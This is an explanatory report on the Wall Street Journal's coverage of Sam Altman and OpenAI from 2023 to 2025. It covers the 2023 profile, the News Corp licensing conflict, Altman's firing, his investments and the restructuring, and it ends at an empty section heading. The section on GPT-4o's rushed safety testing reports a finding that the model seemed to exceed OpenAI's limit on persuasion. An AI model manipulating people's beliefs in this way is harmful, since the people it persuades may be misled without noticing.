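# The Wall Street Journal's Reporting on Sam Altman, OpenAI and Rival AI Labs, 2023 to 2025

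## The newspaper, the company and the March 2023 profile

The Wall Street Journal is a US business newspaper. Between March 2023 and the end of 2025, it published many reports on OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The reports covered Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, his private investments, OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, and its competition with rival laboratories. One of the reporters, Keach Hagey, turned part of this work into a biography, *The Optimist*, published in May 2025.

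OpenAI's stated purpose was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to do so safely. A charity controlled the business and was supposed to keep that purpose ahead of profits. Whether a chief executive tells the directors what they need to know is a routine question for a business newspaper, and usually shareholders' money is at stake. At OpenAI, it was also a question about whether the charity's control worked.

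OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so it published none of the regular filings required of listed companies. Until Musk v. OpenAI produced sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026, most of what the public knew about the inside of the company came from journalists. The investigative reporter Ronan Farrow praised Hagey's work in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, but he thought nobody yet had a definitive understanding of the alleged lying behind Altman's dismissal.

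### OpenAI in early 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, among its founders. Musk left the board in 2018. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (Prakash, 2023) gives two accounts of why. Musk said that OpenAI's work conflicted with Tesla's expansion into AI, while the news site Semafor had reported that he offered to lead OpenAI and left when the offer was rejected. Both could be true, but if Musk had wanted to run OpenAI, that would affect how to interpret his later complaints about its commercial turn.

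In 2019, the OpenAI nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It was called a capped-profit company because investors could earn a return only up to a limit. When a TIME interviewer asked Altman why the public should trust a for-profit company like OpenAI, he answered that "we're not a for-profit company" and described it as a nonprofit with a capped-profit subsidiary.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, so investors have the final say. At OpenAI, unusually, the board of the founding nonprofit had the final say. As Fortune put it in a November 2023 headline, the board could dismiss Altman without asking anyone's permission. It did not need Microsoft's permission either.

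Microsoft's place in that headline reflects how much it had invested in OpenAI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached a million users in as little as five days. In early February, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had invested $10 billion the month before, which put OpenAI on track for a valuation of $29 billion.

According to Semafor, Musk was furious about ChatGPT's success. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft." A month later he asked how a nonprofit to which he had donated about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, and why everyone didn't do the same if it was legal. Altman replied on the journalist Kara Swisher's podcast that most of this was untrue. He said that OpenAI was an independent company and that Microsoft did not even have a seat on the board.

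Altman had the stronger formal argument, since Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI. But OpenAI needed billions of dollars and got them from Microsoft, so it had reason to care what Microsoft thought, whatever the charter said. In March 2023 nobody had yet seen the board try to use its power against the wishes of the company's funders, as it would in November.

### "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader"

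The Journal published Berber Jin and Keach Hagey's profile of Altman at the end of March 2023. Days earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on the dangers of AI, had argued in *Time* that building superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The New York Times published its own Altman profile the same weekend. The Profile, a newsletter that recommends magazine profiles, devoted the subject line of its issue *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader* to Altman, and its digest preserves some of the Journal's main quotations.

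One of the contradictions in the profile's title was that Altman feared what would happen if companies released AI recklessly, while his own company was setting the pace. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, about two weeks before the profile ran. Altman told the Journal that AI was "potentially very good, potentially very terrible."

OpenAI had an answer to the charge of recklessness. Altman told Swisher that the company had decided against making all its technology freely available, to prevent "havoc", while still offering wide access to its tools. This position is coherent, because the public can use the system while OpenAI keeps the ability to change it or switch it off, but it doesn't address the worry that each release pushes competitors to hurry. Altman's tone also varied. He told the Times that short-term hype about these systems was "totally out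 of control", a reassurance that Futurism's *Well, That's Convenient* described as convenient for someone selling them. Kelly Sims, a board adviser to OpenAI, was kinder, telling the Times that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the debate club." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took criticism from both extremes as a sign that the company was doing something right, though it was at least as much a sign that both were upset.

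The other contradiction was that Altman distrusted profit as a motive for developing AI but ran a business in a multibillion-dollar commercial partnership with one of the largest companies in the world. The Journal's most striking evidence that his distrust was sincere was that he had taken no direct financial stake in OpenAI. This was very unusual, because founders of successful Silicon Valley start-ups normally get rich from their shares.

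Altman's explanation was partly that he wanted to avoid temptation. "Like most other people, I like watching scores go up," he told the Journal, and he preferred "not having that be any factor at all." He described his larger aim as a new world order in which machines free people for more creative work. Fortune (2023) reported that he gave a plainer reason at a Bloomberg technology conference that June, saying he already had enough money. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up incubator Y Combinator and was Altman's mentor there, had given the Times the same reason in March, along with another, that Altman likes power.

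Altman's lack of a stake in OpenAI removed one bad incentive. A chief executive who owned a tenth of a $29 billion company would have about $2.9 billion depending on its valuation, and might talk himself into releasing a model that he would otherwise hold back. But the capped-profit company still needed revenue, and its investors still wanted returns. Fortune pointed out in June that Altman's lack of a financial interest did not mean OpenAI would stop pursuing commercial opportunities. If Graham's second explanation is right, money was the wrong thing to look at anyway, because running the leading AI company brings plenty of power with or without shares.

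The word "direct" matters because Fortune's report also mentioned an "immaterial" indirect interest through Y Combinator, which Altman had once run. The literal claim that he had no direct equity has held up well. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reported that he still had none in April 2026 and that his salary was $66,000 in 2024. As the article's title suggests, the argument then moved to companies that Altman partly owned and that might do business with OpenAI.

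Altman cooperated with the profile and spoke on the record about his own motives. Such access is valuable, but not everything he said can be checked in the same way. A document could confirm or refute whether he owns shares in OpenAI, while only he can testify to whether he wants money to play no part in his decisions. Readers in March 2023 got both claims from him together and could easily have treated the second as being as well supported as the first.

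Ian Haworth, reviewing Hagey's biography in the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, described the book as an extension of the 2023 profile, with many elements that the profile had not explored deeply and many that it had not mentioned. The profile's statement that Altman had no stake in OpenAI did not cover the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name and that Altman legally owned until 2024. According to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director whose remarks Quartz reported, the board did not know that he owned the fund.

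### The reporters and their sources

Hagey came to AI from the media beat. She had worked at The Village Voice, CBS News and Politico before joining the Journal, where she covered the owners and executives of media companies. In 2018 she published a book on Sumner Redstone's fight to keep control of Viacom and CBS. Her interest in who really controls a company, and in what its directors knew, prepared her well to cover OpenAI. Jin covered start-ups and their investors, and he and Hagey were still sharing bylines on OpenAI in October 2025. The third main writer was Deepa Seetharaman, a technology reporter who covered OpenAI and the wider industry.

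The Wall Street Journal's reports draw on interviews with named people, documents and unnamed sources, which deserve different amounts of trust. A named source takes responsibility for a statement. When Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board after the upheaval of 2023, told the Journal that Altman had "consistently followed policies" on his investments, readers knew whose judgement it was and could allow for his position. Surviving documents are better still, because a court can later compel someone to produce them and everyone can compare the text with the article.

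Unnamed sources usually appear as "people familiar with the matter". The reporter knows who they are, and normally an editor does too, but readers learn only that the sources were in some position to know. They might be directors, investors or former employees with a grievance, and two of them might have heard the same story from the same third person. People inside a secretive company often can't speak under their own names, and a newspaper that refused to quote them anonymously would have to rely mostly on press releases. A claim that rests only on unnamed people may be true, but it remains provisional until a document or sworn testimony supports it.

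People who give a reporter access also get to shape the story. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* admired *The Optimist*, noted that Hagey had access to Altman and many of the other main characters, and said that the book could be called "the authorised version".

### News Corp's deal with OpenAI

The Journal's owner, News Corp, is a publishing company controlled by the Murdoch family. On 22 May 2024, News Corp and OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) sets out the terms. OpenAI gets current and archived content from News Corp's main news titles, including the Journal, Barron's, the New York Post, The Times of London and The Australian. It may display that content in answer to users' questions and use it "to enhance its products". News Corp also agreed to share journalistic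 expertise. The deal does not cover News Corp's other businesses.

OpenAI's announcement does not mention training AI models, but the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday carried, reported that the content was for training as well as answering questions.

Neither company would discuss the price. The reported figure, more than $250 million over five years, came from a Journal article by Seetharaman, Alexandra Bruell and Sam Schechner. Nieman Lab (2024) quoted the three reporters' description of the deal as "among the biggest, if not the biggest" that OpenAI had reached with a publisher. The payment combines cash with credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to The Verge's summary, which is preserved in beSpacific's *OpenAI's News Corp deal licenses content from WSJ, New York Post*. The total averages about $50 million a year, whereas The Information had reported three weeks earlier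 that Google would pay News Corp $5 million to $6 million a year under a separate agreement.

The Journal has a conflict of interest because its reporters investigate OpenAI while its owner, News Corp, takes OpenAI's money and does better if OpenAI stays solvent and friendly. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, used the announcement to praise "principled partners in Sam Altman and his trusty, talented team". Since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Thomson's own reporters had been trying to establish whether he was trustworthy. The newsroom was also in a weak position. NPR's *'Wall Street Journal' layoffs continue, despite lucrative AI deal and record profits* (2024) described job cuts there about a week after the announcement. The paper's editor, Emma Tucker, wanted its coverage to be "revelatory".

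Readers cannot avoid the problem by switching newspapers. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright instead of signing a deal, as Axios' *News Corp. strikes content licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) pointed out, so the Journal's biggest rival had the opposite interest. News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, has also sued an AI company, the search firm Perplexity, in a case filed in October 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024). *News Corp CEO Warns of 'Slimy Sea of AI Slop'* (Katz, 2026) reported that Thomson was still hinting at more licences and threatening more lawsuits in August 2026. Articles in the Journal about AI companies may therefore concern a firm that pays its owner, a firm that its owner is suing, or a competitor of either.

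The Journal's articles about OpenAI disclose that News Corp, the paper's owner, has a content-licensing partnership with the company. The disclosure omits the deal's value, which the original story put at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The deal could not have softened the March 2023 profile, which came out fourteen months earlier. Later coverage offers some evidence that the Journal remained willing to criticize Altman. In early June 2024, less than two weeks after Thomson's tribute, it published a long and unflattering investigation of Altman's outside investments, and it returned to the subject in April 2026. A smaller effect, such as an editor becoming less keen to run another story about OpenAI, would be much harder to detect because there would be no article to examine.

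## How the Journal explained Altman's firing

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and quickly tried to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed sides, signed a letter threatening to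 follow him there. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, under a new board that included only D'Angelo of the four who had fired him.

The directors said very little about their reasons, even to their own executives, and reporters had to work them out.

### Effective altruism as the first explanation

On 22 November the Journal published "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley", about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risk from AI. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, and in October she had co-written a paper that praised the safety practices of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. According to a summary written at the time, the Journal also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed Toner in an internal chat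 channel that Sutskever could read, and had talked about ending the company's associations with effective altruism.

The guess was reasonable, but directors' connections are weak evidence of their motives. Shear, whom the directors themselves had chosen, had already denied that they dismissed Altman over a disagreement about safety. By Christmas Eve the Journal had shifted its emphasis to Altman himself. In "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets", Deepa Seetharaman and colleagues reported that he had lost the confidence of senior people at all three organizations he had led.

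Toner gave her own account in May 2024. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright.

### The claims in the March 2025 excerpt

The Journal's fullest explanation appeared on 28 March 2025, as an extract from Keach Hagey's forthcoming biography under the headline "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarize its main claims. Mowshowitz called the piece by far the best researched on the subject. Hagey argued that Altman had told people things that weren't true, and had failed to tell the directors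 things they needed to know, including that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Effective altruism had almost disappeared from the explanation.

According to Hagey's story, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review risky model releases before launch, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. This should be the easiest claim to check, since such a board would normally keep a record of its approvals. Without that record, the claim rests mainly on Toner. She said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. That is consistent with the claim but doesn't independently confirm it, because she is also the person who made the discovery in Hagey's story.

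Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. In his summary, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman allowed the test, while DeepLearning.AI's summary mentions only that he failed to tell the directors about it. The second charge is milder and easier to believe, because Microsoft ran the test and Altman may not have been able to prevent it. Either way, directors can't act on a partner's breach of the safety procedure if they don't hear about it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the 2026 trial, counted the India deployment among the red flags that led to the firing. McCauley testified that she was concerned Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work.

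The India test was separate from a later dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, though some coverage of the trial conflates the two. Altman allegedly did not tell the directors about something Microsoft had done in India. The later dispute was over an allegedly false statement he made to Murati about OpenAI's own release. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the safety board, but the head lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied saying so.

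Murati confirmed the core of this under oath. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reported that a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, and she answered "no". She had checked with Kwon and found that the two men's accounts were "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She called the difference a "misalignment". Because Murati heard from both men, her testimony is good evidence that their accounts differed, but weaker evidence of why, since Altman might have misunderstood Kwon.

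Coverage of the trial can give the impression that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review, but he was answering a hypothetical question. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Mowshowitz, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, considered the decision to skip the review defensible and objected only to the alleged lie about the lawyers.

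Hagey reported that after Toner's paper came out, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz thought this incident was enough by itself to justify the firing. Toner's seat mattered because the board had only six members. Without her, the three directors who worked at OpenAI would have outnumbered the two who didn't.

The evidence here is better because McCauley, the best authority on what she said, testified about the episode at trial. Toner had said in 2024 that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. In 2023 a person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. Sutskever's testimony partly supports Altman, since it shows that some of the discontent with Toner was real, even if Altman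 invented McCauley's. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like Toner's, and at one point he supported removing her.

### Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo

Lawyers in Musk v. OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three directors who did not work at OpenAI, probably at D'Angelo's request. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

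Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo asking what Sutskever had done to check it. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had included a story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator that Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but had not asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. It "didn't occur to me", he said, because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had since come to think that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation."

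A serious weakness of the case is that Murati contributed to Sutskever's memo, the directors' decision, Hagey's excerpt and much of the trial testimony, or to the events they describe. Counting these as four separate bodies of evidence overestimates how well the case is supported.

The case still rests on more than Murati's word. Screenshots show what someone wrote, no matter who supplied them, although the supplier chooses which ones to hand over. Sutskever also had some direct experience of Altman's conduct. Hagey reported that Altman had promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research, and that months of work were lost as a result. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

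The directors also had their own complaints. Toner testified that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media and that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, remembered the board voicing "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the launch. Her account doesn't depend on Murati, but she isn't neutral, as she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

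Toner testified that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for the firing. She said the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Neither was a disinterested witness, since both had voted to fire Altman and lost their seats when he returned. But they had also watched him for years and knew firsthand what he had told them.

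### How well Hagey described Sutskever

At the deposition, the lawyers showed Sutskever the excerpt. He said he had not spoken to Hagey for it and did not know who had. That made his testimony an unusually good check on her reporting, which described his private thoughts.

When Eddy read him Hagey's statement, Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement. He said he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became possible after several directors left. He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His doubts therefore dated from late 2022 or earlier, before Toner's paper and the announcement of GPT-4 Turbo, so neither could have first turned him against Altman.

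Hagey had also written that the employees' reaction astounded Sutskever because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever corrected this, saying he had only expected them not to "feel strongly either way". Her source had understood his plan but exaggerated his hopes. Small errors like this are to be expected when a reporter learns what someone was thinking from another person.

### The directors' silence and Murati's change of side

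Murati helped to bring Altman back even though she had supplied much of the evidence. By Hagey's account, the directors kept quiet largely to protect her as a source. They didn't explain the firing properly to her even when they asked her to take Altman's job. She and other executives then gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to leave otherwise. Mowshowitz pointed out that protecting Murati was a reason to keep her name from other people, but not to withhold an explanation from her.

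Mira Murati's testimony helps explain her position. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said that he undermined her and was sometimes deceptive. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could consistently tell the directors that Altman misled people and still be appalled when they fired him overnight.

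Since Murati opposed the dismissal, she had less reason than Toner or McCauley to make Altman's conduct sound worse than it was. But she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and has her own reputation to protect. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 relayed a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) that Murati told a June 2026 conference OpenAI would probably have disintegrated without her quick action. It also recounted Toner's less flattering testimony that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realizing that she was the wind.

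### The Thiel dinner and the place of safety

Hagey opened the excerpt with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned his friend Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI. Thiel said that half of OpenAI believed "this stuff" and that the safety people would destroy the company. Mowshowitz accepted that the conversation took place but objected that it had nothing to do with the firing, as Hagey's own evidence showed later in the excerpt. He complained that readers who stopped early would come away with the wrong cause.

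Mowshowitz had argued since 2023 that Altman's conduct was the real reason for the firing, so he was pleased to find support for his view in the rest of the excerpt, but he is right about the evidence. None of Hagey's main claims is about a director trying to slow down AI on effective altruist grounds. The dinner is more useful as evidence about Altman. Mowshowitz allowed that fears of this kind may have led Altman to try to get rid of Toner, and the Journal's 2023 report that executives discussed effective altruism in the chat channel supports that possibility.

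Safety still belongs in the story. The claims about the enhancements, the India test and GPT-4 Turbo all involve a safety procedure, and McCauley testified that the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". The directors' behaviour after the firing also partly supports the older explanation. They discussed merging with Anthropic and making its head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering" (Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever, who was "very unhappy" about the idea, remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. He also recalled her telling executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission.

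The merger talks show what some directors were prepared to accept once Altman had gone. They are poor evidence of why the directors removed him, since they came after the firing and ended almost at once. The testimony best fits the view that the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed him, and that this mattered so much to them because their job was to oversee a technology they thought dangerous.

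### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. He said of the firing, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and he regretted the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider. His statement about his intentions could be true even if he told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements when it had approved one, provided that he believed it.

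Any single episode might well have been a misunderstanding, but Toner had argued two years earlier that Altman always had an innocuous explanation, and that after enough of these the directors could no longer believe him. Her argument depends on the evidence for the individual episodes, which is much stronger for some than for others.

Altman had a stronger case against how the directors carried out the firing. Lopatto reported his testimony that he told them it was "a terrible way to execute it". Sutskever came close to agreeing when he said in his deposition that the process "was rushed", which he attributed to the directors' inexperience in board matters. At the trial he said that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He thus gave a reason for reversing the decision without withdrawing any of his accusations. In the deposition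 he confirmed that the memo's opening charge had been his view when he wrote it. He had little financial incentive to confirm it, since he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

The new board had commissioned its own review from the law firm WilmerHale. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, oversaw it, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between him and the old board, not to concerns about product safety. This explanation is closer to Hagey's later one than to the Journal's first.

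The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is narrow, because directors may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't oblige them to, and the old board needed only to have lost confidence in him. The trial did not settle the matter either, because Musk's case, which he lost according to KQED, was about OpenAI's charitable purpose. WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed some 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but according to The New Yorker they produced no written report. Outsiders therefore can't compare the lawyers' conclusions about the GPT-4 approvals, or about the remark Altman attributed to McCauley, with witnesses' later sworn testimony.

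## Altman's investments, OpenAI's restructuring, Musk and the cost of the AI race

Some of the directors who fired Altman had also worried about his private investments. They felt that without proper disclosures they couldn't tell how he might gain from deals he struck for OpenAI, according to an April 2026 Journal report that Business Today summarized. By then the Journal had been writing about those investments for almost two years.

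### How Altman can profit without OpenAI shares

In June 2024 the Journal published "The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich". It reported that Altman had stakes in more than 400 companies, that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion, and that some of the companies did business with OpenAI. According to Quartz, Bret Taylor responded that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed all potential conflicts.

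The discussion site Reddit is the easiest case to follow. Before it went public in March 2024, entities connected with Altman owned 8.7% of it, more than twice the share of its co-founder Steve Huffman, according to Fortune. Altman's holdings were worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). In May, OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's content, and Reddit's stock rose 13%, a gain of about $78 million on a $600 million stake. OpenAI paid Reddit and not Altman, whose gain came from the higher share price. Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman’s decade-old investment in Reddit*, put the stake at over $1 billion by October, though there were many other reasons for Reddit's shares to rise. Altman had sold the stake by the end of 2025.

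At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the Reddit negotiations. Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms, which he called a "standard corporate recusal". According to GeekWire, he also said that the $200 million deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board wanted him there because he knew the most about it. That may be a good reason to include him, but a negotiator shapes a deal before directors vote on it, so this was a much weaker safeguard than most people would understand by "recusal".

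Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, is a harder case and involves more money. Altman invested $375 million in it in 2021, chaired its board and owned roughly a third of it. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on what investors believe about its future customers, and a promise from OpenAI could change those beliefs. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and told them it was a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later, but OpenAI has never received any power from Helion. Altman said of the agreement that he was "recused from it on both sides".

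The Journal's April 2026 follow-up, by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, reported that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, over six times its previous valuation, even though it was running low on cash. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted the technology. Some stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages would end up in court. OpenAI declined to invest but took an option to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion cited that contract in talks with investors.

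Helion then raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, as Deutscher reported in *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (2026). Its earlier valuation was $5.4 billion. Altman's stake, worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, would now be worth more than $4 billion. OpenAI had refused to join the funding round, and it is unclear how much of the increase is due to its contract with Helion.

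Days before Altman testified, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him asking for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. The letter cites the Journal for the Helion proposal and the nervous employees, so it gives those claims political weight but doesn't corroborate them. A document that Molo showed in court supports the Journal's main point much better. It listed Altman's interests, worth more than $2 billion in total, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Besides Helion, these included $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

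The list doesn't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal from any of these companies. That would take evidence that it overpaid or passed over a better supplier. The sums also vary widely. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025, a small amount relative to his fortune.

Altman also confirmed in court his indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He still has no direct equity, but his 2023 explanation that he preferred money not to be a factor at all is now much less convincing, because OpenAI's choice of suppliers and partners can change his wealth by hundreds of millions of dollars, and he has taken part in some of those choices.

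### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Axios, not the Journal, was first to report on Altman's most unusual holding. *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported in February that he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he had once called a "corporate venture fund". OpenAI had launched it in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies, and by May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments, some of it from outside investors such as Microsoft. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had not been reinstated after his firing, but got no answer.

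A regulatory filing of 29 March 2024 ended Altman's ownership and control of the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Someone can legally own a fund without taking its profits, and OpenAI's explanation is plausible for a company with such an awkward structure. But it doesn't address Helen Toner's complaint that Altman kept presenting himself to the board as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The directors could in principle have found his ownership in federal securities filings, as Axios did, but they shouldn't have had to search there to learn what their own chief executive owned.

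### Safety testing and the restructuring

In late September 2024, Deepa Seetharaman reported in the Journal that the effort to turn OpenAI into an ordinary business was straining the company. Her most serious claim was that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference.

Within days, Fortune's Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed parts of her account in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*. They reported that the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams begged Mira Murati for more time, but she told them that the date could not move. They preliminarily concluded that GPT-4o was safe to launch. Afterwards, a researcher found that it seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI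 had said it would not release a model rated "high" on any of its safety measures, and the researcher thought GPT-4o might deserve that rating.

OpenAI replied that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process", that "medium" was the right rating, and that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests. This could well be right, although OpenAI was judging its own model. The company also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is a poor argument about persuasion, because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to report it.

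Fortune had several sources, all anonymous, and some may also have spoken to the Journal. But an earlier newspaper report, carried by the Sun Journal, also said that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI's own safety document, the *GPT-4o System Card*, says that outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March until late June, so testing began long before the nine days and continued for weeks after the launch. OpenAI probably rushed the final assessment rather than the testing as a whole.

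Meanwhile, Altman was telling staff that the nonprofit would give up control of the business. The plan would also remove the limit on investors' returns. OpenAI published more detail in December 2024. Fortune reported that the nonprofit would own part of the new company and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have been wealthy but would have had no power over the technology it was founded to oversee.

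OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. It completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. The restructuring also removed the limit on returns. The 2024 reports had described OpenAI's intentions correctly, but the outcome was more favourable to the nonprofit.

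It is unclear whether the nonprofit uses its power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to The Next Web. He doesn't run the charity and might not know, though Microsoft had been its largest business partner for years.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

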